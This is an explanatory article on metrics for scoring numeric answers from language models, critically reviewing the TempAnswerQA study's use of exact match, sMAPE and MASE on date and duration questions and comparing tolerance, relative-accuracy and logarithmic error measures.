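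In arithmetic questions, the plausible range comes from the question itself. One example asks how long it would take to bake 15 cakes if 2 cakes take 16 minutes and 46 seconds at the same rate. The answer is 2 hours, 5 minutes and 45 seconds, but Microsoft's Phi-4-mini gave 127 hours and 30 minutes. The paper shows that this is absurd with a rough calculation, since even 15 times 20 minutes is only 300 minutes. That check doesn't use the lengths of other tasks in the benchmark. sMAPE compares the answer directly with the true duration and gives an error of 97%.

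The spread of the answers is a better guide to plausibility when all the questions are about the same kind of real-world quantity, such as the ages at which handball players made their senior debuts. Even then, a scale from an independent register of players would be better than one from the answer key, because adding a question wouldn't change it. Abbood and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic groups are not as good as a dataset with a carefully justified deviation for every question, and they call for further checks, ideally by people.

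## What sMAPE and MASE showed on questions about time

Abbood and colleagues used TempAnswerQA to compare EM with sMAPE and MASE. They report that a different model ranks first under sMAPE and that MASE changes the ranking far more. The scores of every run, listed in the paper's appendix, suggest that much of the change came from how the evaluation handled unreadable answers and from a few extreme values, rather than from the typical size of the models' errors.

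### Building the benchmark

Every question comes from one of two older benchmarks. TempTabQA contains questions about facts in Wikipedia tables. Its "head" split covers popular pages, and its "tail" split covers pages with fewer readers, which models are less likely to have memorised. Test of Time is an artificial benchmark with an arithmetic split of everyday calculations with times and dates, and a semantic split of questions about randomly generated networks of facts.

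Abbood and colleagues went through both by hand and kept the questions whose answer is a date or a length of time, including ages. They dropped "Who was the spouse of Art Carney in 1970?", for example, because the answer is a name. They also removed 115 answers that are hard to score as a single number, such as date ranges, lists of several answers and "every first Monday of the month". This left 1,103 head, 634 tail, 1,016 arithmetic and 681 semantic questions.

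They then labelled each question with the unit and format of its answer, so that a program could convert a model's text into a number, a date or a length of time. If an answer mixed units, they used the smallest.

| Unit of the answer | Test of Time | TempTabQA |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 411 | – |
| Minutes | 38 | – |
| Days | 100 | 94 |
| Months | 50 | 85 |
| Years (durations and ages) | 229 | 1,194 |
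| Calendar year | – | 305 |
| Full date | 328 | 59 |
| Total listed | 1,156 | 1,737 |

The Test of Time column leaves out 541 of the 1,697 questions in that half of the benchmark. The missing questions probably have years as answers, because the semantic split alone has 681 questions, and the paper's chart of their answers shows only years.

The counts also point to an inconsistency in the sMAPE scores, which are supposed to exclude dates. The scores cover 1,373 questions on TempTabQA, exactly the number of durations, but 1,369 on Test of Time, which excludes only the 328 full dates. The evaluation therefore seems to have treated calendar years in Test of Time as ordinary numbers. About half of the semantic questions ask in which year something happened, and sMAPE barely distinguishes a wrong year from the right one.

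### Six models and two kinds of prompt

The study tested six open models from 2024 or early 2025: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini. Each model answered every question twice, once with instructions only (zero-shot) and once with a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot). Across the four splits, this gave eight runs per model.

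For TempTabQA, a model had to reason step by step and then write its result after "Final Answer:". For Test of Time, it had to return a JSON object. An unreadable answer counted as wrong in EM and as a 100% error in sMAPE, but was excluded from MASE.

The format of the prompt greatly affected how many answers were readable. Abbood and colleagues compared TempTabQA's original prompt with a version laid out as a chat. With the chat version, the share of responses that contained the required words rose from 44.5% to 99.6% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 82.0% to 74.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. They used the chat version for every model. For Test of Time, they wrote the beginning of the JSON object for the model to continue. In a trial with three models and 50 questions each, this cut unreadable answers from 17 to 3.

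### A new leader under sMAPE

The next table averages each model's scores over the four splits.

| Model | EM | sMAPE, all runs | sMAPE, few-shot | sMAPE, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.8% | 11.5% | 7.3% | 15.7% |
| Phi-4 | 69.7% | 12.4% | 6.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.5% | 8.4% | 6.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 13.7% | 11.3% | 16.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 57.4% | 16.3% | 11.9% | 20.7% |
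| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 23.6% | 17.4% | 29.8% |

Qwen2.5-14B ranks third on EM and first on sMAPE, while the other five models stay in the same order. The rank correlation between the two metrics is −0.92 on TempTabQA and −0.82 on Test of Time. Both correlations are negative because a high EM is good and a high sMAPE is bad.

Abbood and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-14B is a better choice than Llama-3.3-70B if keeping errors small matters more than a high exact-match (EM) score. They point to Qwen's improved mathematics and better understanding of structured data. However, its lead comes entirely from the zero-shot runs. With worked examples in the prompt, Phi-4 has the lowest sMAPE, and the top three models are within one percentage point of each other.

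The zero-shot gap comes mostly from formatting. On TempTabQA, the program could not read 320 of Llama-3.3-70B's 1,737 zero-shot answers (18%), compared with 37 of Qwen2.5-14B's (2%). If unreadable answers were as common for durations as for dates, they added about 18 points to Llama's average sMAPE of 21%. The average error on Llama's readable answers would then be about 3.5%, half of Qwen's 7%.

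Penalising unreadable answers is reasonable because software that needs a number can't use them, but it means a high sMAPE doesn't show that a model makes large numerical errors. Even Llama's answer of 0.057 days for the 418-day journey to Mars adds only 0.07 points to an average over 1,373 questions.

They also argue that EM undervalues models that come close, because some runs have both an EM and an sMAPE of around 20%. In the arithmetic split, Llama-3.1-8B with worked examples has an EM of 20.6% and an sMAPE of 23.7%. But giving the mean as the answer to every question in that split results in an sMAPE of 24.3%, and giving the median results in 23.1%. An sMAPE in the low twenties is therefore not evidence that a model understood the questions. Three zero-shot runs were about 10 to 15 points worse than these constant answers.

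Phi-4 is a better example of a model whose wrong answers are close to the correct ones. Its few-shot answers to the arithmetic questions have an EM of 55.7% and an sMAPE of 7.1%, so its wrong answers are off by roughly 16% on average, even with unreadable answers counted as 100% errors.

Abbood and colleagues also used a program to extract and recompute each calculation in the models' written reasoning on Test of Time. Models that reached the right final answer had usually made fewer calculation mistakes. This link was strongest for the smaller models and the Llama models, and weakest for the Qwen models. It suggests that faulty arithmetic causes some of the errors, and the paper proposes giving models a calculator to find out how many.

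### How one run changes the MASE ranking

Under MASE, Llama-3.1-8B moves from last place to second. The first column of scores below shows the average of all eight runs, which gives the same ranking as the paper. The other columns summarise the same runs differently.

| Model | Mean of eight runs | Median of eight runs | Mean without the zero-shot tail run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.26 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
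| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.55 | 1.42 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.89 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Phi-4 | 2.96 | 0.33 | 1.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.31 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.34 | 2.37 | 3.37 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks second because of its zero-shot run on the tail split, where it scored 1.66 and the other five models scored between 8.72 and 27.06. It ranks fifth without that run, and also fifth by median. The median ranking matches the EM ranking except that the bottom two models swap places.

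Every model's average MASE is above 1, as Abbood and colleagues note, but half of the 48 runs scored below 1. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.37 or less in seven of its eight runs and 8.72 in the other.

The zero-shot score of 8.72 is hard to explain as a lack of knowledge, because the same model scored 0.19 on the same questions when the prompt included worked examples. If about 520 of its zero-shot answers were readable, their scaled errors added up to about 4,400 more than they would have at an average of 0.19. Under per-item scaling, a single question could account for the whole difference. An answer that is wrong by 44 years would be enough if the true answer were 0.01 years from the mean.

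The paper reports rank correlations of about −0.4 between EM and MASE on both halves of the benchmark, as evidence that MASE ranks models differently. The Test of Time figure combines the arithmetic and semantic runs. The appendix scores give correlations of −0.85 for the arithmetic runs alone and −0.89 for the semantic runs alone, so the two metrics largely agree within each split. Combining the splits weakens the correlation because EM averages 36% on arithmetic questions and 72% on semantic ones, while MASE has no similar gap.

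On TempTabQA, the correlation between EM and MASE is −0.24 for the tail split and +0.10 for the head split. They therefore disagree mainly on the Wikipedia questions, where extreme scores and missing answers have the most influence.

### Answers that drop out of MASE

MASE leaves out unreadable answers, so it scores the models on different questions. Llama-3.1-8B's zero-shot score on TempTabQA covers 1,225 of the 1,737 questions, while Qwen2.5-14B's few-shot score covers 1,727. The table compares the share of readable answers on all of TempTabQA with the scores on its head split. The first number in each cell is few-shot and the second is zero-shot.

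| Model | Readable answers | EM, head split | MASE, head split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88%, 71% | 75.3%, 63.4% | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 97%, 77% | 79.4%, 61.3% | 0.34, 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96%, 82% | 83.7%, 74.6% | 0.20, 0.17 |
| Phi-4-mini | 99%, 96% | 77.1%, 73.1% | 0.52, 7.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98%, 98% | 79.1%, 77.8% | 4.47, 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99%, 98% | 81.7%, 76.3% | 0.63, 3.91 |

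Without worked examples, the first three models lost many answers and their EM fell by 9 to 18 points, yet their MASE improved. This can happen when wrong answers become unreadable and are left out of the average. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and has a scaled error of 5 on each of the others, so its MASE is 0.5. If five of the wrong answers become unreadable, its MASE falls to 0.26, although the model is no more accurate and its output is less useful. The appendix doesn't show which answers were unreadable, so this may not be what happened to all three models.

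An evaluator could avoid the problem by comparing models only on questions for which every model gave a readable answer, or by replacing each unreadable answer with a fallback such as the mean. It also helps to report how many answers each score is based on, as Abbood and colleagues do in their appendix. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark about clock changes and time zones, similarly reports the median error in seconds and the share of answers with a measurable error.

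### Constant answers that beat the models

Besides the mean baseline, whose MASE should be 1 but isn't, the appendix includes a baseline that always gives the median.

| Split | Best run | Worst run | Always the mean | Always the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.17 | 7.45 | 7.35 | 2.25 |
| Tail | 0.17 | 27.06 | 123.88 | 2.29 |
| Arithmetic | 0.15 | 3.47 | 4.60 | 2.96 |
| Semantic | 0.11 | 11.34 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

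On the tail split, the median baseline beats seven of the twelve runs on MASE. One of these is Qwen2.5-14B's zero-shot run, which answered 73.6% of the questions exactly right but has a MASE of 16.09. The baseline answered none exactly right and has a MASE of 2.29. sMAPE gives a more believable result, 8.6% for Qwen and 31.2% for the baseline. Abbood and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline's success is a reason to suspect outliers.

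On the semantic split, the median baseline scores 0.04 and beats every model, including Llama-3.3-70B, which got about 90% of the answers exactly right. Abbood and colleagues attribute this to most of the true answers lying in the 1980s, so the median is never far off. But scaling should cancel this advantage, because the divisor shrinks along with the errors. Under pooled scaling, the median can't score below 0.5.

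One possible explanation is that the baseline and the divisor grouped the questions differently. Suppose the baseline used separate medians for durations and calendar years, while the divisor used a single mean of about 1,000 for both. Every true answer would then be nearly 1,000 years from the mean, and an error of 40 years would score only 0.04. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the mean baseline scores 0.26. But if the divisors on this split were too large, the models' scores on it are also too low.

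### Errors of exactly one

On TempTabQA, 49.5% of the readable errors (1,853 answers) were off by exactly one unit, usually a year, while only 6.7% were off by two. Errors of one were also the most common on Test of Time, at 11.6%. Counting every off-by-one answer as correct would raise the average EM from 73.6% to 82.5% on TempTabQA and from 50.5% to 55.4% on Test of Time.

Abbood and colleagues mainly attribute these errors to ambiguity, such as an unknown birthday. The distribution of errors fits this explanation. Durations in years make up 69% of TempTabQA's answers but 81% of its off-by-one errors, while calendar years make up 18% of the answers but 6% of these errors.

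Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the off-by-one errors on Test of Time. Its "trick" questions, which test whether a model knows when to count the first and last day of a period, make up 7% of the questions but 22% of the off-by-one errors. Each has one correct answer, so an off-by-one answer is a counting mistake. Test of Time reports the same excess of off-by-one errors in duration questions and suggests imprecise arithmetic as a possible cause.

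Abbood and colleagues also cite a study by Khodja and colleagues, in which language models assigned a higher probability to years just outside an event's true dates than to the correct ones. Khodja and colleagues suspect that the training text mentions events most often around the time they start and end. The TempAnswerQA paper doesn't count how many off-by-one answers were to ambiguous questions, so it is unclear how many of the errors are excusable.

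sMAPE treats these errors mildly unless the true answer is very small. MASE does so only if the divisor isn't close to zero, so the paper's claim that both metrics weight these errors adequately is more convincing for sMAPE.

A small error can also matter a lot if another calculation depends on it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) chains time questions so that one answer becomes an input to the next. In one example, a person's age in days determines how often a couple returns to a restaurant, and the model must find the date of their next visit. If the couple has already returned five times, an interval that is one day too long makes the next visit six days late.

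### Errors that are too high or too low

Abbood and colleagues split the wrong answers by whether the error was positive or negative. They don't define a positive error, but their formulas subtract the correct answer from the model's answer, so a positive error presumably means the model's answer was too high.

| | Negative errors | Positive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Time, sMAPE | 24.7% | 21.6% |
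| TempTabQA, sMAPE | 22.8% | 29.3% |
| Test of Time, MASE | 1.40 | 3.98 |
| TempTabQA, MASE | 0.55 | 48.09 |

The paper concludes that positive errors are much larger than negative ones, and that this matters wherever overestimates and underestimates have different consequences. Some difference is expected, because overestimates of a duration have no upper limit.

The mean of 48.09, however, is a poor guide to a typical answer, because the standard deviation of those scores is 334.8. A small share of the answers could produce both figures. If 2% of the positive errors scored about 2,400 each and the rest scored almost zero, the mean and standard deviation would match those reported. TempTabQA had about 3,740 readable errors in total, so if half of them were positive, 2% would be fewer than 40 answers. Six models answered each question twice, so these answers could come from only four questions.

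### The claim about synthetic training data

Both Llama models do well in the paper's MASE ranking. Abbood and colleagues say these are the only models in the study not trained on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models or programs. They compare Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, which has a similar size and architecture but a much worse average MASE, and conclude that the training data must explain the gap. They suspect that synthetic data distorts a model's sense of which dates and durations are realistic.

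The paper doesn't support this premise well enough. All six models are instruction-tuned, and developers commonly use model-written examples for that tuning. A model can therefore learn from synthetic data even if its original training text contained none.

The scores don't support the claim well either. Llama-3.1-8B has the lower MASE in all four TempTabQA runs, which fits the idea that its answers better reflect real lives and careers, but it gave no readable answer to far more of those questions. On Test of Time, Qwen2.5-7B has the lower MASE in three of four runs, and the fourth is almost a tie at 1.19 against 1.18. Phi-4, which the paper describes as trained on synthetic data, has the second-best median MASE of the six models.

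A reliable gap between Llama and Qwen would not show that synthetic data caused it, because the two companies' training data differ in many other ways, including the sources, the languages and the amount of mathematics. A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same data, add synthetic text for only one, and compare their errors on the same set of readable answers. Abbood and colleagues present their explanation as a suspicion in the results section, but they write more firmly in the abstract that MASE reveals gaps in knowledge "especially when trained with synthetic data".

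They acknowledge that neither sMAPE nor MASE covers every answer and that questions with the same unit may have little else in common. They call for checking the metrics against human preferences or a separate dataset, and for other ways of scaling the errors.

### Results from later models

More recent papers have tested other models on Test of Time, but they report accuracy rather than sMAPE or MASE. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 66.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano 32.0%. Both are small, inexpensive models, much less capable than the best available in late 2026. Phi-4 scored 27.4%, although it had an EM of 56% to 84% on the Test of Time questions in TempAnswerQA. The questions were not the same, but formatting probably explains part of the difference, because the official scoring program marks any answer it can't parse as wrong.

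The same paper shows that better formatting doesn't always come with better answers. When the researchers added explicit format rules to the prompts for their own benchmark, the share of Phi-4's answers in a valid format rose from 74.6% to 97.8%, but its EM fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. A metric that counts unreadable answers as 100% errors could have improved despite the drop in EM.

*Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Before any extra training, their accuracy ranged from 15% to 72% on Test of Time's arithmetic questions and from 28% to 56% on its semantic ones. These figures include questions with non-numeric answers, so they aren't comparable with the TempAnswerQA results.

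The study also gives some indirect support to the idea that knowledge matters in questions about time. The researchers labelled each question with the abilities it requires, then trained the models on questions that call for calculation or logic. Across the six models, performance improved more on questions that depend mainly on everyday or social knowledge than on those that depend mainly on calculation or logic. However, the study didn't compare models with and without synthetic training data. It reuses the 2025 paper's method of converting dates to a common format, but scores answers only as right or wrong.

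## Other ways to score numeric answers

The smallest change to exact match (EM) is to accept any answer within a set tolerance of the truth. Other methods average the score over several tolerances or measure errors on a logarithmic scale.

### Accuracy within a tolerance

With a relative tolerance $\tau$, an answer is correct if its error is at most that share of the true value:

$$A_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|\hat{y}_i-y_i| \le \tau\,|y_i|\,\big].$$

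The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\tau=0$ this is EM on values instead of text, so "1.5 × 10^4" matches "15,000".

*OfficeQA Pro* allows no error by default, because the software company Databricks wanted its benchmark to match the precision of real financial work. Its 133 questions draw on 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins. Even with the documents, agents running the leading models of March 2026 answered only 34.1% correctly on average. A strict standard also helps because the Treasury often revised its statistics in later issues, so the same quantity can have several published values that differ slightly. An answer that is 0.3% off could come from rounding or from the wrong issue, and a 1% tolerance would accept both.

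Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues (2026) accept answers within 1% of the correct value in *AfriEconQA*, a benchmark of 4,138 questions about World Bank reports on African economies, so 78% matches 78.2%. They warn that a figure for the wrong year or country can look plausible. One report projected that poverty in Burkina Faso would fall by 2.6 percentage points between 2023 and 2024 and by another 3.3 points by 2025. A model that answers 3.3 for the first period has read the wrong figure. This answer is wrong under the 1% tolerance, but its sMAPE is only 12%.

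A relative tolerance, like MAPE, depends on where the scale's zero is. One per cent of 2025 is about 20 years, so a 1% tolerance would accept a date that is 20 years off, and a grader has to exempt calendar years from the rule. A relative tolerance is also too strict for small whole numbers. An answer that is off by one passes only if the true value is at least $1/\tau$, which is 20 for a 5% tolerance and 100 for a 1% tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, for example, an answer of 41 fails if the person's true age is 40.

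### Several tolerances at once

A single threshold treats errors of 4.9% and 5.1% as completely different. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessBench*, give partial credit instead. Their benchmark has 3,392 problems in wireless network engineering, many with numeric answers. They calculate the relative error as

$$\epsilon = \frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{\max(|y|,\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An error of up to 1% earns full credit, up to 5% earns 0.9, up to 10% earns 0.7, and anything larger earns nothing. Averaged over a set of answers, this is a weighted mean of three tolerance accuracies:

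$$0.1\,A_{1\%} + 0.2\,A_{5\%} + 0.7\,A_{10\%}.$$

The 10% threshold has most of the weight, so the score still drops sharply there, from 0.7 for an error of 9.9% to zero for an error of 10.1%.

Tong and colleagues report that the tolerance added 16.2 points to the scores of models without tools but only 5.6 to those of agents with them. With the tolerance, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 68.0% without tools, and an agent with tools reached 84.6%. Near-exact scoring would therefore put GPT-4o at about 52% and the agent at about 79%, widening the gap from 17 points to 27. Both gaps reflect more than ability, because the agent could look up radio conditions that GPT-4o had no access to.

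*WirelessBench* also gives zero to answers in the wrong unit, even when the digits match. For example, 30 dBm is a power of one watt, while 30 dB is a ratio of 1,000. Mistakes of unit or magnitude made up 23% of all errors. Another rule gives zero if the answer's power of ten differs from the reference's. Tenfold errors already fail the 10% threshold, so they don't need this rule. Taken literally, it would also reject 9.99 when the truth is 10.0, because 9.99 is $9.99 \times 10^0$ and 10.0 is $1.0 \times 10^1$.

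Relative error causes a subtler problem with power levels, which the benchmark converts to dBm. Zero dBm means one milliwatt, not zero power, so dBm is an interval scale like degrees Celsius. If the truth is 30 dBm and the answer is 33 dBm, the relative error is 10% and the answer earns 0.7. In watts, the truth is 1 and the answer is about 2, an error of about 100%.

Mean relative accuracy averages over more thresholds. VSI-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that asks about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos of rooms, uses ten:

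$$\mathrm{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\tau\in\{5\%,10\%,\dots,50\%\}}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{|y|}<\tau\right].$$

The benchmark then averages this score over the questions. An answer that is 12% off is within eight of the ten tolerances and scores 80%. The score is roughly $1-2\epsilon$ until the error reaches 50%, and zero after that, so mean relative accuracy behaves much like MAPE with each error capped at 50%. Like MAPE, it penalizes low answers less than high ones. An answer that is too low by a factor of 1.67 (60% of the truth) scores 20%, while one that is too high by the same factor scores zero.

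### The log of the answer over the truth

To treat overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally, an evaluator can score the logarithm of their ratio:

$$q_i = \ln\frac{\hat{y}_i}{y_i}.$$

The log ratio $q_i$ is +0.69 for an answer twice the true value and −0.69 for an answer half the true value. The average of $q_i$ shows whether a model tends to overshoot or undershoot, and the average of $|q_i|$ shows how far off it usually is. If the average $|q_i|$ is 0.41, answers are typically off by a factor of $e^{0.41}$, or about 1.5. Like sMAPE, the log ratio doesn't depend on the unit.

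*A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2021; first published in a journal in 2015) proposes replacing MAPE with this measure because MAPE is biased towards low forecasts. In simulations where errors grew in proportion to the quantity, the log ratio was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model. A log ratio suits proportional errors best, so the simulations don't show that it would also do better on data with errors of constant size.

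Tofallis also proved that a model fitted by minimising the squared log ratio predicts the geometric mean. The reason is easy to see for a single answer $a$ to an uncertain quantity $Y$. The expected value of $(\ln a-\ln Y)^2$ is lowest when $\ln a$ is the mean of $\ln Y$, so

$$a^* = e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln Y]}.$$

For a fair die, the geometric mean is the sixth root of 720, about 2.99. It lies between MAPE's best answer, 2, and the arithmetic mean, 3.5. With the absolute log ratio, the best answer is the median, as it is for MAE and MASE.

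sMAPE increases with the absolute log ratio but levels off for large errors. The two metrics therefore always rank two positive guesses at the same value in the same order, but their averages over several values can rank sets of guesses differently. The log ratio is undefined if the true value or the answer is zero, or if they have opposite signs.

Logarithms also appear in research on how language models represent numbers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes, simple regressions that estimate a value from a model's internal activations. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of a number in the text, so an error of 1 meant the estimate was off by a factor of two. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the recovered numbers had a median relative error of 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers.

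On the scientific papers, half of the numbers the probe recovered were within 19% of the truth, but many others must have been much further off, because the probe explained only 51% of the variation in the logarithms. On the artificial prompts, it explained over 99.8%.

Yuchi and colleagues also asked the models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote the correct answer 50% to 70% of the time, while a classifier trained on their internal activations was right more than 90% of the time. A score based on written answers can therefore understate the information inside a model. But the size probes didn't transfer well between ordinary and scientific notation, so they can't simply replace scoring the text.

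### Errors in orders of magnitude

With base-10 logarithms, the error is in orders of magnitude. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used this measure for Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. They tested 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 questions, with true answers from $10^{-29}$ to $10^{90}$.

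The median error was 1.86 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 72. The mean was 3.65 and the largest error was 142. To limit the effect of such answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič cap each error at 5:

$$\mathrm{MAE@5} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(|\log_{10}\hat{y}_i-\log_{10}y_i|,\ 5\big).$$

Without the cap, one error of 142 orders would add 0.27 to an average over 529 answers. With the cap it adds 0.009.

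sMAPE would be nearly useless here, because at least half of all the answers would score between 97% and 100%.

The study also classifies an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if its error is at most 0.5, a factor of about 3.2, and as catastrophic if its error exceeds 2, a factor of 100. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of answers were correct to the order of magnitude and 30% to 63% were catastrophic.

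The sign of a log error shows whether an estimate was too high or too low, so the researchers could also check for systematic bias. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at about 2 million. With a slope in the middle of the range they found, a model would estimate a true value of 2 billion as roughly 200 million. An average sMAPE would not reveal this pattern.

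On the same scale, averaging the logarithms of 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the errors on each question had been equally likely to be high or low. Averaging helped so little because, for a typical model, about 91% of the variation in error came from its average miss on each question, which more samples can't remove.

The precision of the reference answers also matters. For a second set of 500 questions, the answer key records only a power of ten. If the true value is 9,000, the key holds $10^3$, so a model that correctly answers 9,000 would have an error of 0.95 and fail the 0.5 threshold.

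### sMAPE on rivers, peppers and follower counts

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* used sMAPE for quantities of very different sizes. The study covers the heights of 1,000 buildings and 997 mountains, the lengths of 999 rivers, the capacities of 999 stadiums and the enrolments of 1,000 universities. It also covers the populations of 1,000 cities and 196 countries, the atomic numbers of 118 elements, the heat ratings of 45 chilli peppers and the social media followings of 999 people. All these quantities are positive and have a true zero, as sMAPE requires.

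The researchers tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked for each number in three wordings and kept the answer in which the model was most confident. Larger models tended to have a lower sMAPE, but the trend was mild, and even the largest made substantial errors. Every model did best on atomic numbers and worst on follower counts.

Neither extreme measures knowledge alone. Follower counts change constantly, so part of the error may come from an outdated reference value. For atomic numbers, sMAPE is too lenient. Answering 78 instead of 79 for gold gives an error of only 0.6%, even though 78 is the atomic number of a different element, platinum.

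The study was mainly about how models compare two items, such as which of two rivers is longer. This calls for another metric, the share of pairs that a model's own numbers put in the right order. A model that doubled every value would have an sMAPE of 33% and a perfect score for order. A model can also have a low sMAPE and a poor score for order. The next table uses three of the study's examples, with sMAPE on the 0 to 100% scale. The last two columns use the figures that the model wrote while reasoning about the comparison.

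| Item | Truth | Direct answer | sMAPE | Figure while reasoning | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Davis | 979 m | 2,160 m | 37.6% | 1,482 m | 20.4% |
| Grand Colombier | 1,534 m | 1,686 m | 4.7% | 1,547 m | 0.4% |
| Dragon's Breath pepper | 2,480,000 | 1,000,000 | 42.5% | 2,500,000 | 0.4% |
| Trinidad Scorpion Butch T pepper | 1,463,700 | 1,400,000 | 2.2% | 1,400,000 | 2.2% |
| River Breg | 49 km | 120 km | 42.0% | 30 km | 24.1% |
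| River Krka | 73 km | 76 km | 2.0% | 70 km | 2.1% |

In each pair, one direct answer is close and the other is off by a factor of more than two, which is enough to reverse the order. With reasoning, the model got all three comparisons right. The examples are hand-picked, but the pepper result shows how much a score can depend on the prompt. Qwen3-8B's error on the same fact is 42.5% with one prompt and 0.4% with the other.

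A mistake in the answer key can also produce a large error. The paper lists Yemen with about 2.8 million inhabitants, which may be a misprint for 28 million, although the country has more than 30 million. If the answer key contained 2.8 million, a model that answered 30 million would get an sMAPE of 83%. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their own key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible mistakes. A faulty reference can make a model lose at most one question under EM, but it can outweigh many correct answers under a metric with no upper limit.

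### Six answers under seven metrics

The next table scores six invented answers. The scaled error, which MASE averages, uses an assumed average distance between the true answers in each group and their mean: 10 years for ages, 5 years for building times, 4 km for pipelines, 20 years for dates and 1 for numbers of children. Higher is better for the first three scores, and lower is better for the other four.

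| Truth and answer | EM | Within 5% | Mean relative accuracy | MAPE | sMAPE | Scaled error | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 48, answer 48 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Age 48, answer 47 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Built in 10 years, answer 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.3% | 2 | 0.30 |
| Pipeline of 2 km, answer 2,000 km | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99,900% | 99.8% | 499.5 | 3.00 |
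| Year 1969, answer 1979 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| No children, answer 1 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 100% | 1 | Undefined |

The metrics disagree most clearly about the wrong year. This ten-year error passes the 5% tolerance, gets full marks for mean relative accuracy, and looks better than the one-year error in age under MAPE, sMAPE and the log error. Only the scaled error ranks the two sensibly, rating the ten-year error five times as bad as the one-year error. That ratio depends on the groups the evaluator chose.

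For the question about children, sMAPE rates an answer of one child as slightly worse than a pipeline length that is a thousand times too long. The scaled error ranks it between the wrong year and the doubled building time. Three of the other metrics give no score, so the evaluator would have to drop the question or invent a rule for it.

The metrics also differ in how much worse they rate the pipeline answer than the doubled building time. The two answers are equally wrong under EM and both accuracy measures. The pipeline's error is 3 times as large under sMAPE, 10 times as large when measured in orders of magnitude, about 250 times as large when scaled and 999 times as large under MAPE. The pipeline would account for 99% of the average of the six scaled errors.

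These differences can change which of two models scores better. Suppose Model J answers nine of ten questions about durations exactly and gives an answer 1,000 times too large on the tenth, while Model K is 20% too high on all ten.

| Metric | Model J | Model K | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 90% | 0% | J |
| Within 5% | 90% | 0% | J |
| Mean relative accuracy | 90% | 60% | J |
| MAPE | 9,990% | 20% | K |
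| sMAPE | 10.0% | 9.1% | K |
| Mean orders of magnitude | 0.30 | 0.08 | K |

MASE with pooled scaling would also favour K, unless J's slip fell on a duration far shorter than the others. Which model is better depends on how people use the answers. Someone who reads each answer would probably notice a journey of 10,000 days and prefer J. A program that adds up the durations without checking them would do better with K.

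### Choosing a metric for the question

A metric is defensible if the errors it counts as large are the ones that do the most harm to whoever uses the answer. The following conditions apply to the metrics above.

| Metric | Defensible when | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| EM on values | Only one value is usable | The answer is an estimate |
| Accuracy within a tolerance | The user has a known margin of error | The margin is arbitrary or the answer is a year |
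| Mean relative accuracy | Rough estimates are useful up to about 50% off | Errors beyond 50% differ in importance |
| MAPE | Truths are well above zero and large slips are rare | One slip can dominate the average |
| sMAPE | Quantities are positive and most errors are within a factor of ten | Truths can be zero or negative, or are dates |
| MASE with pooled scaling | Answers are of one kind and their spread is a fair yardstick | The group mixes different kinds of answer |
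| Log error, with a cap if needed | Positive quantities span many powers of ten | A difference of a few per cent matters |

The tolerance should come from the task rather than from other benchmarks. For example, if a surveyor's instrument is accurate to 2%, a 2% tolerance for lengths has a clear meaning. When the right tolerance is unclear, evaluators can report accuracy at each of several tolerances, which shows whether a model's advantage depends on the one chosen.

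EM is the right metric for labels such as account numbers, where no measure of distance is appropriate. The same goes for atomic numbers when they are used to identify an element.

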